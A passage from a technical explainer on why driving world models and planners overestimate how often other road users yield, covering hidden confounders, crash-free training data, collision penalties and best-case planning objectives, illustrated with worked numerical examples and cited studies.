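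The signal reveals a hidden common cause, something missing from the model's input that influences both the recorded driver's action and the other person's response. Here the cause is the other driver's willingness to yield, which leads that driver to wave and later to brake.

Some invented numbers show the size of the error. Suppose a cue of this kind is present in half of all encounters at the junction. Recorded drivers go 90 per cent of the time with the cue and 10 per cent of the time without it. Once they go, the other driver yields 95 per cent of the time if the cue was present and 20 per cent if it was not. Two thousand recordings then contain these cases:

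| | Encounters | Waiting car went | Other driver then yielded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cue present | 1,000 | 900 | 855 |
| No cue | 1,000 | 100 | 20 |
| Total | 2,000 | 1,000 | 875 |

The other driver yielded in 87.5 per cent of the recordings in which the waiting car went. A robot that cannot detect the cue and always goes would meet encounters with and without the cue equally often. The other driver would yield in 950 of 1,000 encounters with the cue and 200 of 1,000 without it, or 57.5 per cent overall.

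Write u for the presence or absence of the cue. The two figures average the same yield rates with different weights:

p(yield | go) = Σ p(yield | go, u) × p(u | go) = 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.20 × 0.1 = 0.875

p(yield | do(go)) = Σ p(yield | go, u) × p(u) = 0.95 × 0.5 + 0.20 × 0.5 = 0.575

The recorded drivers' choices raise the cue's weight from 0.5 to 0.9.

Step-by-step overwriting does not remove this error. The order of events is already correct, since the other driver responds after the car has gone. The error arises because the model learned the 87.5 per cent figure from recordings in which the scene x does not include the cue.

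Whether the robot then acts wrongly depends on the costs. If a failed entry in the earlier junction example costs 20 instead of 100, because it ends in an emergency stop rather than a crash, and the other costs are unchanged, the planner enters at a predicted cost of 3.4 instead of waiting at a cost of 4. The true expected cost of entering is 9.1.

Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) state in *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* that conditioning on an action gives the same forecast as intervening only when the recorded action carries no information about the world beyond what the history already contains. Seff and colleagues accept this limit for MotionLM, whose forecasts approximate interventions only "in the absence of confounders" (common causes). They also report that hidden causes did not prevent strong forecasting results. But as with a future leak, accuracy on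 recordings cannot reveal this error, because 87.5 per cent would be the right answer in the test recordings too. Tang and colleagues' test would not reveal it either, because that test detects only future leaks.

### The robot's own movement as false evidence

Replanning can make the error grow, because each new forecast is based partly on the robot's latest actions. Suppose recorded drivers who had begun to go then chose whether to continue before the other driver had responded. Again, they continued 90 per cent of the time with the cue and 10 per cent without it. After a driver has chosen to go and then to continue, the odds that the cue was present are 81 to 1, so the forecast probability of yielding rises from 87.5 to 94 per cent. If a robot makes the same two moves and the other driver has given no sign either way, the correct probability is still 57.5 per cent.

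Ortega and colleagues demonstrated this effect with a game of five slot machines, one of which pays out 75 per cent of the time and the others 25 per cent. They built a model of an expert who knows the best machine and picks it 60 per cent of the time, then had the model play 20 rounds without that knowledge. In one version the model treated its own earlier choices as the expert's, and two of three runs settled on a wrong machine. In the other version it treated them as interventions, so that only the payouts counted as evidence, and by the end all three runs mostly chose the best machine.

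Ortega and colleagues could make this correction because they had specified the hidden variable themselves. They call the problem open for a model that learns from recorded demonstrations alone. They also argue that more data would not solve it, since the hidden variable would still have influenced the expert's choices even in a dataset containing every possible sequence of events. At the junction, a million more recordings would only make the 87.5 per cent estimate more precise. Ortega and colleagues expect the effect to be small where the model's observations are rich enough to reveal the hidden variable.

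### Braking that appears to cause collisions

A hidden common cause can also make a safe action look dangerous. Drivers brake hard mostly when something is wrong, so hard braking and collisions tend to occur together in recordings.

Suppose one encounter in ten contains a hazard that the driver can see but that is missing from the model's input, such as a child between parked cars. Drivers brake in 90 per cent of encounters with the hazard and in 10 per cent of the others. When the hazard is present, 2 per cent of drivers who brake have a collision, compared with 10 per cent of those who do not. Without the hazard, nobody collides. The first three columns of figures describe 10,000 recordings, and the last gives the collision rate if every driver took the listed action.

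| Driver's action | Recordings | Collisions | Recorded rate | Rate if every driver did this |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Braked | 1,800 | 18 | 1.0% | 0.2% |
| Did not brake | 8,200 | 10 | 0.12% | 1.0% |

Braking looks about eight times as dangerous as not braking, although it cuts the true risk to a fifth.

Qu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, describe a driving planner with a correction for this error. Its world model includes a risk head, a small network that reads the predicted future of a candidate plan. For each of the next 16 steps, 1.6 seconds in all, the head gives the probability that a collision has happened by then. Qu and colleagues warn that a head trained only on recorded outcomes can learn to rate a plan as riskier because it brakes. They therefore add a braking-monotonicity loss, a training penalty that applies when harder braking raises the predicted risk:

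1. The software copies a recorded sequence of actions and lowers the acceleration command at every step by the same random amount, between 0.1 and 0.5 on a scale from −1 (full brake) to 1 (full throttle). The steering stays the same.
2. The world model predicts one future for the recorded sequence and one for the copy, starting from the same scene.
3. The risk head gives a risk pₖ at each step k of the recorded sequence and a risk qₖ at the same step of the copy.
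4. The penalty is the average of max(0, qₖ − pₖ) over all steps and over the types of event that the head predicts, which in one of the two simulators also include running a red light or a stop sign.

The penalty is zero if the copy with more braking looks no riskier than the original. Calculating it requires no record of what would have happened if the driver had braked harder. Training changes only the risk head in response to this penalty, because the world model could otherwise reduce it by making the recorded future look more dangerous.

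The loss encourages the right ordering where braking really is safer, but it is an average penalty over training examples, so the trained head can still break the rule, especially for plans unlike those in training. The loss also sets no minimum benefit for braking. In the example with the child, braking cuts the risk to a fifth, yet a head that gave the same risk with and without braking would incur no penalty. Finally, the loss does not change the forecast of other people's movements. The world model could still predict that a driver will make way for an accelerating robot, and the risk head would then assess a future in which the driver had done so.

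Braking is also not always safer, since the car behind may fail to stop. Qu and colleagues switched the loss off while they adapted their model in MetaDrive, a simulator in which the other cars replayed recorded tracks and could not avoid a slowing robot. They did not compare versions of the system that differed only in this loss, so its effect on driving is unknown. When the finished system collided, its risk head had given a probability above one half beforehand in only about one in twenty cases.

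A similar rule for yielding would be hard to write. Engineers know whether braking usually raises or lowers the risk, but pulling out may lead one driver to yield and another to speed up.

### Causal confusion in imitation learning

Models that learn to drive by copying a human can make a related mistake. In *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) gave the example of a model that sees both the road and the dashboard. In the recordings, a dashboard light comes on as soon as the driver brakes, so the model learns to brake when the light is on. When the model drives, it fails to brake for a pedestrian because the light is off. A model that cannot see the dashboard drives better, although it has less information.

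De Haan and colleagues reprint results from another group that fit this explanation. Two models had learned to drive in a video game, one with a record of the car's past positions and one without. The model with the record made better predictions on held-out recordings (a perplexity of 0.834 against 0.989, where lower is better). But it drove worse, averaging 6.5 collisions and 2.9 interventions, compared with 3.4 and 1.3 for the other model, though the collision counts varied widely.

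*Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) connects this problem with the false evidence that Ortega and colleagues described. In both, a hidden variable creates a misleading correlation. In the dashboard example, that variable is the hazard on the road, which makes the driver brake, and braking turns on the light.

The usual remedy for the dashboard problem does not help when a wave is missing from the input. De Haan and colleagues train one network that can work with any subset of its inputs. They then look for the right subset by asking an expert what to do in situations where the subsets disagree, or by driving with different subsets and comparing the results. This works if the true reason for braking is somewhere in the input, as the pedestrian is in the example, but no subset can recover a signal that the input never contained. *Learning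 Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) similarly criticizes several practical methods for assuming that the hidden cause is directly observable or present somewhere in the observations.

### Recording the missing cue

In the invented junction example, a predictor that was given the cue would estimate a 95 per cent chance of yielding when the cue was present and a 20 per cent chance when it was absent. Both figures would hold whether the decision was a robot's or a recorded driver's.

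If a detector misses some cues, the error affects fewer encounters but is larger among them. Suppose the robot's cameras detect 80 per cent of the cues and never report one that is absent. Of 2,000 encounters, the cameras then report no cue in 1,200, or 60 per cent, but 200 of those contain a cue that they missed. The recorded drivers saw those 200 cues. They went in 280 of the 1,200 encounters, and the other driver yielded in 191 of the 280, or 68 per cent. If a robot went in all 1,200, the other driver would yield in only 32.5 per cent. The error in these encounters is 36 percentage points, compared with 30 across all encounters when there was no detector.

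Many recordings don't include the cues people reacted to. *Causal Transfer for Imitation Learning and Decision Making under Sensor-shift* (2020) used highD, a collection of drone recordings of highway traffic, to learn how a leading car's acceleration affects the car behind. The study left out the indicator lights because the recordings gave no ground truth for them. A predictor trained on such data could not learn how the recorded drivers reacted to the lights, so adding a camera to the robot would not help.

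Extra inputs may also do harm, as the dashboard example shows. *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (2022) adapted the highD dataset so that the weather, a hidden cause, affects both a neighbouring car's braking and the outcome of the drive. An imitator that ignored the neighbour's braking and used only the speed of the car in front matched the distribution of the expert's outcomes almost exactly. The method chose this input from a causal graph that the researchers supplied. Recordings alone do not generally determine such a graph.

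### Varying the robot's actions on purpose

If chance decides whether the robot goes, its decision is unrelated to the cue. Half of the encounters in which it goes will contain the cue, and the observed yield rate will approach 57.5 per cent even if nobody knows what the cue is. About 400 such trials would measure the rate to within five percentage points. However, the other driver would fail to yield in about 170 of them, so nobody could responsibly run this experiment on a public road. Engineers could randomise smaller choices there, such as whether to creep forward now or a second later, but the results would apply only to those choices.

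Simulators allow larger variations. Qu and colleagues added random noise and scripted mistakes to simulated driving. In one mistake, the car keeps its throttle steady for half a second to a second after an expert program would have started to brake, provided it can still stop in time. In all the recorded situations where the expert program would brake for a hazard, collisions within 1.6 seconds were about half as frequent when the car braked as when it did not. The comparison shows the protective effect of braking because both groups faced a hazard.

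Khanzada, Sridhar and Kwon (2026), in *BranchDrive*, varied the robot's actions more systematically in CARLA, a driving simulator. They chose 606 moments just before an expert program made a safety-relevant manoeuvre, and ran each one 13 times. In one run, the expert program kept control. In each of the other 12, the car accelerated, braked, steered left or steered right at one of three strengths for 2.5 seconds, and then the expert program took over again. The model's input is the same recorded history for all 13 runs, so it contains no information about which action comes next.

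A model given both the history and the action predicted the car's later position with an average error of 2.20 metres, compared with 4.24 metres given only the history and 4.90 metres given only the action. When the model selected among the 13 actions, its choices fell short of the best available action by 0.150 on a normalised scale, compared with 0.267 for a fixed preference learned from the training data. The selector narrowly failed a test requiring that it not reduce the minimum distance to other road users. Khanzada and colleagues then added a guard that allowed an action only if the predicted distance, minus a margin for prediction error, was large enough. The guard rejected all 12 alternatives every time.

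The benchmark paper does not claim to have measured exact causal effects, because the simulator had to replay each route from its start and the traffic might not have been in exactly the same state when the action began. The benchmark also provides little direct evidence about yielding. Its models predict the car's own path and six summary measures, including time-to-collision and the distance to others, but not the paths of other road users. Software controls those road users, and they do not exchange waves or eye contact.

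Zhang and colleagues tested two video world models, Vista and DrivingWorld, on actions other than the recorded one. They built 186 cases in CARLA, each with an event such as a car emerging from a side street. Each case has a recorded run, a run in which the robot's car accelerates, slows or stops instead, and a run with that alternative action but without the event. The models received the first 1.5 seconds and the alternative action, and generated the next second. On a scale where 0 matches the run without the event and 1 matches the run with it, Vista scored 0.38 and DrivingWorld 0.31.

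These low scores are not necessarily planning errors. Zhang and colleagues asked what would have happened in one episode whose ending was already known. When they gave the models evidence from the recorded ending, the scores rose to 0.70 and 0.67. A planner has no evidence from the future and cannot be expected to predict that a hidden car is about to emerge. The other vehicles also followed fixed scripts, so none could yield or refuse to yield. The researchers collected ten pedestrian cases but left them out of the results because there were too few.

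Neither benchmark measures how much a predictor trained on human driving overestimates yielding because of cues it lacks. To measure this, researchers would have to choose the robot's actions at random in encounters with real people who are free to respond, then compare the observed yield rate with the forecast.

### Recordings of the robot's own driving

A deployed robot's actions depend on its inputs and software, so a wave that its sensors missed cannot have influenced its decision to go. If the predictor receives every input that the planner used, the decision adds no information about the wave, and the conditional and interventional distributions are the same. Recordings from deployed robots also show how people respond to a robot, which may differ from how they respond to a human driver.

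This advantage depends on how engineers collect and select the recordings. A safety driver may take over when they see that the other car is not slowing. If engineers then discard the encounter because the robot did not complete its plan, they remove a case in which the other driver did not yield. A planner that always makes the same choice in the same situation also produces no recordings of the alternatives, so its choices still need some random variation.

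Mixing the robot's recordings with human ones can bring back part of the error. With equal numbers of "go" cases from each, a predictor at the invented junction would learn a yield rate of 72.5 per cent, halfway between the rates at which people yielded to the recorded drivers and to the robot. Ortega and colleagues recommend treating an action and its intervened version as "entirely different symbols". In a driving log, each action would need a label showing whether a person or the software chose it.

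Qu and colleagues found fewer collisions after they retrained parts of their model on its own simulated driving. This retraining can correct several kinds of error at once, so the result does not show how much of the improvement came from removing hidden common causes.

### Bounds when the cue stays hidden

Researchers who can't record the cue or vary the robot's actions can still use the recordings to calculate limits on the forecast's error. Zhang and colleagues cite classical work on such limits by Balke and Pearl and by Manski. The simplest calculation needs no assumption about the hidden cause.

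At the invented junction, recorded drivers went in half of all encounters, and the other driver yielded in 87.5 per cent of those, or 43.75 per cent of all encounters. In the other half the recorded drivers waited, so the data do not show whether the other drivers would have yielded if they had gone. The yielding rate for a robot that always goes is therefore between 43.75 per cent, if none of those other drivers would have yielded, and 93.75 per cent, if all of them would have. The true rate is 57.5 per cent.

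The width of this range equals the share of encounters in which recorded drivers did not attempt the manoeuvre. If drivers attempt it in one in twenty encounters, the range covers 95 percentage points. A planner that relied on the lower limit would almost never attempt the manoeuvre, which brings back the frozen robot problem.

The range narrows if we assume that other drivers would have yielded no more often to the drivers who waited than they did to those who went. This is plausible because many of those who waited had seen no cue. A planner could then treat the recorded rate of 87.5 per cent as a ceiling instead of a best estimate, but the true rate could still be as low as 43.75 per cent.

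## Training data in which dangerous moments end safely

Competent drivers avoid a crash in most dangerous moments. If a car pulls out and the approaching driver does not slow at first, one of them usually brakes or swerves in time, so the recording shows two cars on a collision course that then miss each other. A model trained on many such recordings can learn to predict that cars on a collision course will miss each other. That prediction is unreliable for a robot that will follow its plan to the end.

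Some invented numbers show what is missing. Suppose 10,000 recordings contain a car that starts to pull out at the junction:

| Approaching driver | Car that had started to pull out | Recordings | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slowed | Carried on | 9,300 | 0 |
| Did not slow | Stopped again | 698 | 0 |
| Did not slow | Carried on | 2 | 2 |

A predictor that works step by step, with the robot's movements overwritten, correctly predicts that the approaching driver does not slow in 7 per cent of runs. The software then writes "carry on" into those runs, and the predictor has only two recordings of what happens next. In the other 9,998 recordings the cars stayed apart, so a network that generalises from them is likely to forecast that the driver brakes at the last moment. With the first set of junction costs (1 for a successful entry, 100 for a failed one, 4 for waiting), the predicted cost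 of entering is about 1. If all those runs ended as the two recorded ones did, the true cost would be 7.9, and the robot should have waited.

Hardly any recorded driver carried on, so the remedies for a future leak or a hidden common cause don't help here. Masking the robot's later positions addresses the first and recording the missing cue addresses the second, but both only correct what a model learns from encounters already in the data. Ten times as many recordings of the same kind would add only about 18 collisions.

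Crashes are rare on public roads, and the drivers and safety operators who record the training data resolve most conflicts before they become serious. A model therefore learns what follows a dangerous situation only from encounters that ended safely. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026), from the University of Wisconsin–Madison, calls this survivorship bias.

World models for robot arms have a similar fault. *MiraBench* (2026), a benchmark for such models, includes a case in which a robot tries to lift a milk carton and fails. The instruction described a failed attempt, but the model generated a video of a clean lift. *MiraBench* attributes this to training videos in which most attempts succeeded.

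### Predicting a crash half a second ahead

The Wisconsin researchers tested whether video world models can predict an imminent collision. From MM-AU, a collection of real accidents, they took 100 dashcam videos of collisions involving the car carrying the camera. For each video, they started the prediction at four moments, about 2.0, 1.5, 1.0 and 0.5 seconds before impact. A model received one camera image and the trajectory that the car went on to follow, and generated 25 frames of video. It received no information about how anyone else would move. People who did not know which model had made a video then judged whether it showed a collision.

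Two of the three models, Vista and GEM, already existed. The researchers built the third, which they call a neutral world model, from a general video generator. They trained it on 7,700 clips of routine driving from nuScenes and 7,939 clips from other MM-AU videos, 6,194 of which show a crash. They repeated the clips of turns to balance the manoeuvres, after which crashes made up 41 per cent of the training samples.

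They also changed the training loss to give extra weight to errors inside the boxes around other road users, who take up little of the image but determine whether there is a crash. An ordinary loss counts errors equally across the image, so the background dominates.

Vista and GEM generated few collisions from any of the four starting points, though they generated more from starting points closer to the impact. The table shows the results for the last starting point and two checks for false alarms on clips without a collision.

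| Model | Collisions generated 0.5 s before a real one (100 scenes) | False collisions, accident collection (50 clips) | False collisions, nuScenes (100 clips) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vista | 9% | 2% | at most 1% |
| GEM | 12% | 2% | at most 1% |
| Neutral world model | 86% | 8% | at most 1% |

Uncertainty about the distant future cannot explain the safe endings, since little can change in half a second. A single image does not show how fast another car is moving, but the neutral model worked from the same image. The comparison does not show how much of the gain came from the crash videos, because the neutral model had also trained on footage from the same collection as the test and differed from Vista and GEM in design and loss. The researchers did not report results for a version of it trained without crash videos.

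The false-alarm checks also have a gap, because the collision-free clips from the accident collection are not near misses. They come from the start of each video, before anything abnormal happened. A planner at a junction needs to estimate how often a close approach ends in a crash and how often somebody brakes in time. A model trained on data that is 41 per cent crashes could overestimate the crash rate and still pass both checks.

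Making a model more pessimistic doesn't necessarily make it more accurate. *World Models Dream of Success* (2026), a study of robot arms, describes a trial in which researchers replayed recorded actions with disturbances and labelled every replay a failure, including 580 that had succeeded. The model became less optimistic, but also worse at distinguishing good actions from bad. The values it gave to successful and failing actions differed by 0.103, compared with 0.282 under the study's own method, which used the true outcomes.

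### How the generated videos avoided the crash

For each video that started half a second before impact and showed no collision, the Wisconsin researchers recorded how the collision had disappeared. They used four categories:

- The robot's car left the trajectory it had been given, for example by slowing or stopping.
- The gap stopped closing, because the other vehicle kept pace with the robot's car or the scene froze.
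- The other road user changed speed or direction.
- The other road user vanished from the scene.

The first category was the most common for both Vista and GEM, and the first two together made up nearly two-thirds of each model's 100 scenes. Collisions made up 9 per cent of the scenes for Vista and 12 per cent for GEM, and the last two categories combined made up roughly a quarter for each.

So other people yielding explains only part of the effect. The third category fits that explanation most closely, and some of the second may fit too, since a car ahead that speeds up to match the robot is also making room. In Vista's version of one rear-end crash, the lead car kept pace with the car behind, while in GEM's it accelerated away. In a side collision with a van, the van vanished in Vista's version, and the robot's own car stopped in GEM's.

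When the car in the generated video leaves the planned trajectory, the planner receives a score for the wrong plan. For example, the planner may be evaluating a plan in which the car carries on, but the model generates a video in which it brakes. To correct this, the model has to follow the trajectory it is given, even when that trajectory leads to a crash. Better forecasts of other people's behavior would not correct it.

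### Effects on the choice between plans

The researchers next used Vista and the neutral model to choose between candidate plans. Each model generated one video per candidate. Software then detected the road users in the video, estimated their distance from the robot's car and computed a reward:

R = S × (5T + 5P + 2C) / 12

S is 1 if nothing comes within half a metre of the car. If something does, S is at most 0.5 and is lower the sooner this happens. T depends on how long the car keeps at least a metre from everyone else, P on progress, and C on comfort.

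An optimistic video can distort this reward by hiding the collision that should lower S for the dangerous plan. Optimism can also change what counts as good progress, because P depends on another video from the same model, which shows the car continuing as it was. Slow driving earns a high P if that video shows danger, but if it shows none, the plan that brakes loses points for being slow.

The first test used NAVSIM, a benchmark that scores planned trajectories in recorded driving scenes. Two driving programs each proposed a trajectory, and the researchers selected 200 scenes in which one proposal scored above 0.9 and the other below 0.2. The trajectories chosen using Vista averaged 0.637, and those chosen using the neutral model averaged 0.783. Always choosing the better proposal would have averaged 0.959. Since every failing proposal scored between 0 and 0.2, these averages imply that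 Vista led to the better choice in roughly 58 to 66 per cent of scenes and the neutral model in 77 to 82 per cent, compared with an expected 50 per cent from choosing at random.

These scenes are much harder than ordinary driving because the researchers picked them for the disagreement. The other road users in NAVSIM also don't react to the plan, so a plan that needs somebody to yield can fail even if a real driver would have yielded.

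The second test used a research van on a controlled route in Wisconsin. A safety operator drove it at walking to jogging pace towards a pedestrian dummy on a wheeled cart, which someone pulled across the road. The researchers ran six trials, some with snow and some with the dummy emerging from behind a parked vehicle. They took ten images from each trial, five from before the dummy began to cross and five from when the operator was braking for it. The models then had to choose between carrying on and braking.

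Once the dummy was crossing, the neutral model led to braking in all 30 images and Vista in 30 per cent. Before the crossing, when carrying on was correct, Vista led to the correct choice every time and the neutral model 90 per cent of the time. The neutral model's three errors were all unnecessary braking in the last image before the dummy set off. In one image from a crossing, carrying on received a reward of 0.06 and braking 0.98 with the neutral model's videos, compared with 0.75 and 0.59 with Vista's. In a Vista video of the van carrying on, the dummy stayed about the same distance ahead, so the van never reached it.

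There were only six trials, and the ten images from each show a single approach, so the 60 choices are not independent. The models did not drive the van, and the neutral model takes about 23 seconds to generate one video, which is far too long for a moving vehicle. Because a dummy on a cart cannot yield, the trials do not directly test whether a model overestimates how often pedestrians make room.

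### Adding simulated unsafe driving

Few recorded drivers drive off the road or into the car ahead, so a model has few examples of what happens next. *ReSim* (Yang, Chitta and colleagues, 2025) adds examples from the CARLA simulator. Its world model learned from 4 million clips of driving videos from the web, 85,000 clips from NAVSIM and 88,000 from CARLA. About half of the CARLA clips show hazardous driving.

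To make a hazardous clip, an expert program drove for one second, then another program took over for four seconds. The other program turned the wheel, forced a lane change, or disabled the brakes and applied full throttle to hit the car in front. During training, Yang and colleagues always gave the model the trajectory for CARLA clips, although they withheld it from half of the NAVSIM samples. Without the trajectory, the model could have learned to expect dangerous driving in ordinary scenes instead of connecting the danger to the robot's own path.

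The ReSim paper measured how well the generated videos followed a requested trajectory on 540 samples from Waymo's recordings. A separate network estimated the car's path from each video for comparison with the requested one. The paper also used ReSim to choose between two planners' proposals in 300 NAVSIM scenes where one planner failed and the other succeeded. In that test, another network, trained on rule violations in CARLA, computed a reward from each generated video.

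| Model | Deviation from the requested trajectory (lower is better) | Score of the chosen plans (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Vista | 1.89 | 59.2 |
| ReSim without simulated driving | 1.18 | 69.7 |
| ReSim | 0.86 | 74.1 |
| Real video, or always choosing the better plan | 0.58 | 94.2 |

The simulated clips account for about 30 per cent of the improvement over Vista in each column. The rest came from other differences between the models, including the underlying video generator and the training method. In the second test, choosing with Vista did worse than a plain average of the two planners, which scored 66.8.

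Human drivers had followed the trajectories in the first column. No real video exists for comparison with unsafe trajectories, so Yang and colleagues asked 15 people to judge videos generated by Vista and both versions of ReSim. The full version of ReSim received the most votes for realism and for following the trajectory.

ReSim therefore addresses the most common failure in the accident test, in which the generated car leaves its given path. It is less clear how ReSim affects forecasts of whether other road users will yield. All the staged hazards begin with the robot's own driving, and the simulator's software controls how the other cars respond. Yang and colleagues did not measure how often other road users yield in the videos, and they warn that ReSim may hallucinate in complex scenes with several road users. When training SAFER, Qu and colleagues also staged failures in simulation and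 let them run to their consequences.

### Training penalties for predicted collisions

Engineers can also respond to the lack of crashes by adding a collision penalty to the training loss. The effect depends on whose movements the penalty changes. *ChauffeurNet* (2018) trained a model to drive by imitation, using data with no real collisions. It penalised overlap between the robot's predicted position and the recorded positions of others, and altered some trajectories to create artificial collisions. This teaches the robot to keep clear of people. If the penalty instead applies to forecasts of other people's movements, the model learns to predict that they will avoid the robot.

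Chen, Karkus and colleagues (2023), in *Tree-structured Policy Planning with Learned Behavior Models*, used a penalty of the second kind. They wanted a robot-conditioned predictor that could handle plans no recorded driver had followed, so they added random deviations to the recorded path of the car in the robot's place. Nobody knows how the other drivers would have responded to the altered path. "For the lack of a better choice", Chen and colleagues kept the others' recorded movements as the training target. They then penalised any collision between the forecasts and the altered path, "so that the model learns to avoid the conditioned ego trajectory". (The ego is the robot's car.)

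Without the penalty, the altered cases would teach the predictor that other drivers move exactly as recorded whatever the robot does, and a planner using those forecasts could freeze. But the recordings don't show how strongly drivers would respond to the altered path, so the strength of the predicted response depends partly on the weight engineers give the penalty.

A simplified calculation shows how such a penalty can shift a forecast even when the data are good. Suppose there were unlimited recordings of a robot entering the junction regardless, and the approaching driver yielded in 40 per cent of them. Let q be the forecast probability of yielding, and let w be the weight of a penalty on the probability of a collision, 1 − q. Training then minimises

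L(q) = −0.4 ln q − 0.6 ln(1 − q) + w(1 − q)

The minimum is at the true rate, 40 per cent, when w = 0. It moves to 63 per cent when w = 1 and to 76 per cent when w = 2. More data would not return the minimum to 40 per cent. The planner's collision penalty cannot make up for this either, because it applies only to collisions that the predictor forecasts.

Chen and colleagues tested their planner in 100 simulated scenes with three predictors, each with and without the robot's plan as an input. With the plan, the robot covered more ground in every case. With two of the predictors it also spent less time in collision, but with the third the share of time steps in collision rose from 0.63 to 1.00 per cent. Optimism would produce the third predictor's combination of more ground covered and more collisions, but this comparison changes the input and not the penalty, so it cannot show that the penalty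 was responsible.

Nakamura, Tian and Bajcsy (2024) provide more direct evidence in *Not All Errors Are Made Equal*. They used the same planner and a predictor trained with the same kind of penalty. They ran the two together in 96 simulated scenarios and used a measure of regret to find the 20 in which wrong forecasts had hurt the robot's decisions most. They then retrained part of the predictor on high-regret scenarios and tested it on three they had held back.

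Before retraining, the robot's collision cost in those three scenarios was 10.8. Retraining with the original losses raised it to 14.5, while retraining without the collision penalty lowered it to 7.5. Also removing a term that encourages varied forecasts lowered it to 4.3. Nakamura and colleagues explain that with the penalty the predictor "was unable to learn from the high-regret data", because much of that data consisted of collisions with the robot. The penalty would apply even to a forecast that correctly reproduced such a collision.

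These figures come from one training run per version and only three scenarios, so their size is uncertain. They support the claim that the penalty interferes with learning from crashes. The form of the loss, and the purpose Chen and colleagues gave for it, suggest that the penalty had already made the original predictor expect too much yielding, though this is an inference. In one failure that fits it, the predictor forecast that a stopped truck would accelerate, and the robot started a lane change and collided. However, a future leak could produce the same forecast, as in MotionLM's example of the car in front. Neither study compared how often the predictor forecast yielding with and without the penalty.

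Such penalties remain in use. Selzer and Flohr (2026), in *PlanTRansformer*, penalise closeness between any two road users in their model's forecasts. They report that when the model forecasts interacting road users together, the penalty increases the error in final positions, because the forecasts move away from the recorded endpoints to avoid an interaction. Seo, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Prediction and Planning via Conflict-Aware Disjoint Parameter Training*, train a compact model for robots in crowds. Its forecasting loss includes a penalty for collisions between pedestrians and the robot's planned path, though a later stage of training drops that term. If weighted heavily, a penalty of this kind would come close to assuming that everybody in a crowd will give way to the robot, which is the assumption Trautman objected to.

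## Planners that choose the person's response along with the robot's

A planner can produce an over-optimistic plan even when its predictor is perfectly accurate. Suppose the approaching driver at the junction yields to 90 per cent of cars that enter, and the predictor gives the same figure. The forecast for entering contains one future in which the driver yields and another in which the driver keeps going. A planner that searches all the forecast futures for the best one will pick the future in which the car enters and the driver yields. It has then chosen the driver's response as well as the car's path, although it controls only the car.

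### Best case, expected value and worst case

A planner has to turn the possible responses to each candidate plan into a single score. With c(r, h) again the cost of robot path r when other people move as in h, it can take the lowest cost, the average or the highest:

Best case: J(r) = min over h of c(r, h)

Expected value: J(r) = Σ p(h | x, do(r)) × c(r, h)

Worst case: J(r) = max over h of c(r, h)

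In each case the planner then picks the r with the lowest J. With the first set of junction costs (1 for a successful entry, 100 for a failed one, 4 for waiting) and the correct yield rate of 90 per cent, the scores are as follows:

| Objective | Enter now | Wait | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best case | 1 | 4 | Enter |
| Expected value | 10.9 | 4 | Wait |
| Worst case | 100 | 4 | Wait |

Planners that optimise the robot's and other people's paths together to minimise the robot's cost use the best-case score, because searching for the lowest-cost pair (r, h) is the same as giving every r the h that minimises the robot's cost. The formula contains no probabilities, so the score for entering is 1 whether the driver yields 90 per cent of the time or 9 per cent.

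Such planners usually add a penalty for improbable futures, so that they don't rely on responses nobody would make. One possible penalty is the negative logarithm of the response's probability. If p is the chance that the driver yields, entering then has a total cost of 1 − ln p, and waiting still has a cost of 4 if the driver is sure to carry on. The planner enters whenever p is above 5 per cent, whereas minimising expected cost would mean entering only above 97 per cent. A heavier penalty would raise the 5 per cent threshold, but the cost of a crash would not affect it. If a crash cost 1,000 instead of 100, the expected-cost threshold would rise to 99.7 per cent and the joint planner's would stay at 5 per cent.

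### A five-state example

*Addressing Optimism Bias in Sequence Modeling for Reinforcement Learning* (Villaflor, Huang and colleagues, 2022) reduces the problem to an example with five states and two actions. An agent starts in one state and picks an action, and chance decides which of two end states follows. The numbers are rewards, so higher is better.

| Action | Equally likely rewards | Best case | Expected value | Worst case |
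|---|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 10 or −10 | 10 | 0 | −10 |
| a₂ | 6 or 4 | 6 | 5 | 4 |

Only the best-case objective favours a₁. An agent that uses it predicts a reward of 10 and receives 0 on average.

Two well-known methods choose the person's response along with the robot's actions. Both train a transformer on recordings written as one long sequence of states, actions and rewards, much as a language model trains on words. The Trajectory Transformer plans by beam search, which extends several partial sequences at once and keeps the most promising ones. This works in text generation because the software chooses every word, but in a driving sequence it controls only the actions, not the states that follow them. The search selects states as if it controlled them too, so it keeps the sequence in which a₁ leads to 10 and returns a₁ as the plan.

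The Decision Transformer takes a target for the total reward, called the return, and without searching outputs the action that most often led to that return in the recordings. Users commonly set the target to the highest return in the data. Every recorded run that earned 10 began with a₁, so the model outputs a₁. At the junction, every recorded car that got through at a cost of 1 had entered without waiting, and this would be true no matter how rarely drivers yielded.

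Both failures can occur even when the model is correct. The Trajectory Transformer can predict all four transitions correctly and still choose a₁. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), a Decision Transformer with a high target picks gambles over a better safe action even with unlimited data. The survey also cites a proof by Brandfonbrener and colleagues that methods of this kind find the best policy only under strict conditions, including that actions have nearly certain outcomes. A junction where drivers sometimes yield does not meet that condition.

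A lower target would remove the gamble, but choosing one requires knowing which returns are achievable in each situation. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, 2022) proposed a different correction, ESPER, which groups recorded runs into clusters and uses each cluster's average return as the target, so that luck cancels out. If the clusters in the five-state example matched the actions, their averages would be 0 and 5, and a target of 5 would select a₂.

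### Separating the robot's choices from the world's responses

Villaflor and colleagues' own planner, the SPLT Transformer (for "separated latent trajectory"), uses two networks. A policy model predicts the robot's actions, and a world model predicts what happens around it. Each takes a code as an extra input. A policy code stands for a way of driving, such as following closely or hanging back, and a world code stands for a way in which the traffic might behave. The planner works as follows:

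1. It pairs every policy code i with every world code j, which gives at most 256 combinations.
2. For each pair, the policy model predicts an action, the world model predicts the next state and reward, and the two alternate up to the planning horizon.
3. The planner adds up the predicted rewards, including an estimate for the time after the horizon, to get a return Rᵢⱼ.
4. It finds the lowest Rᵢⱼ for each policy code i and selects the i for which this minimum is highest.
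5. The robot takes the first action of that plan, and the process starts again.

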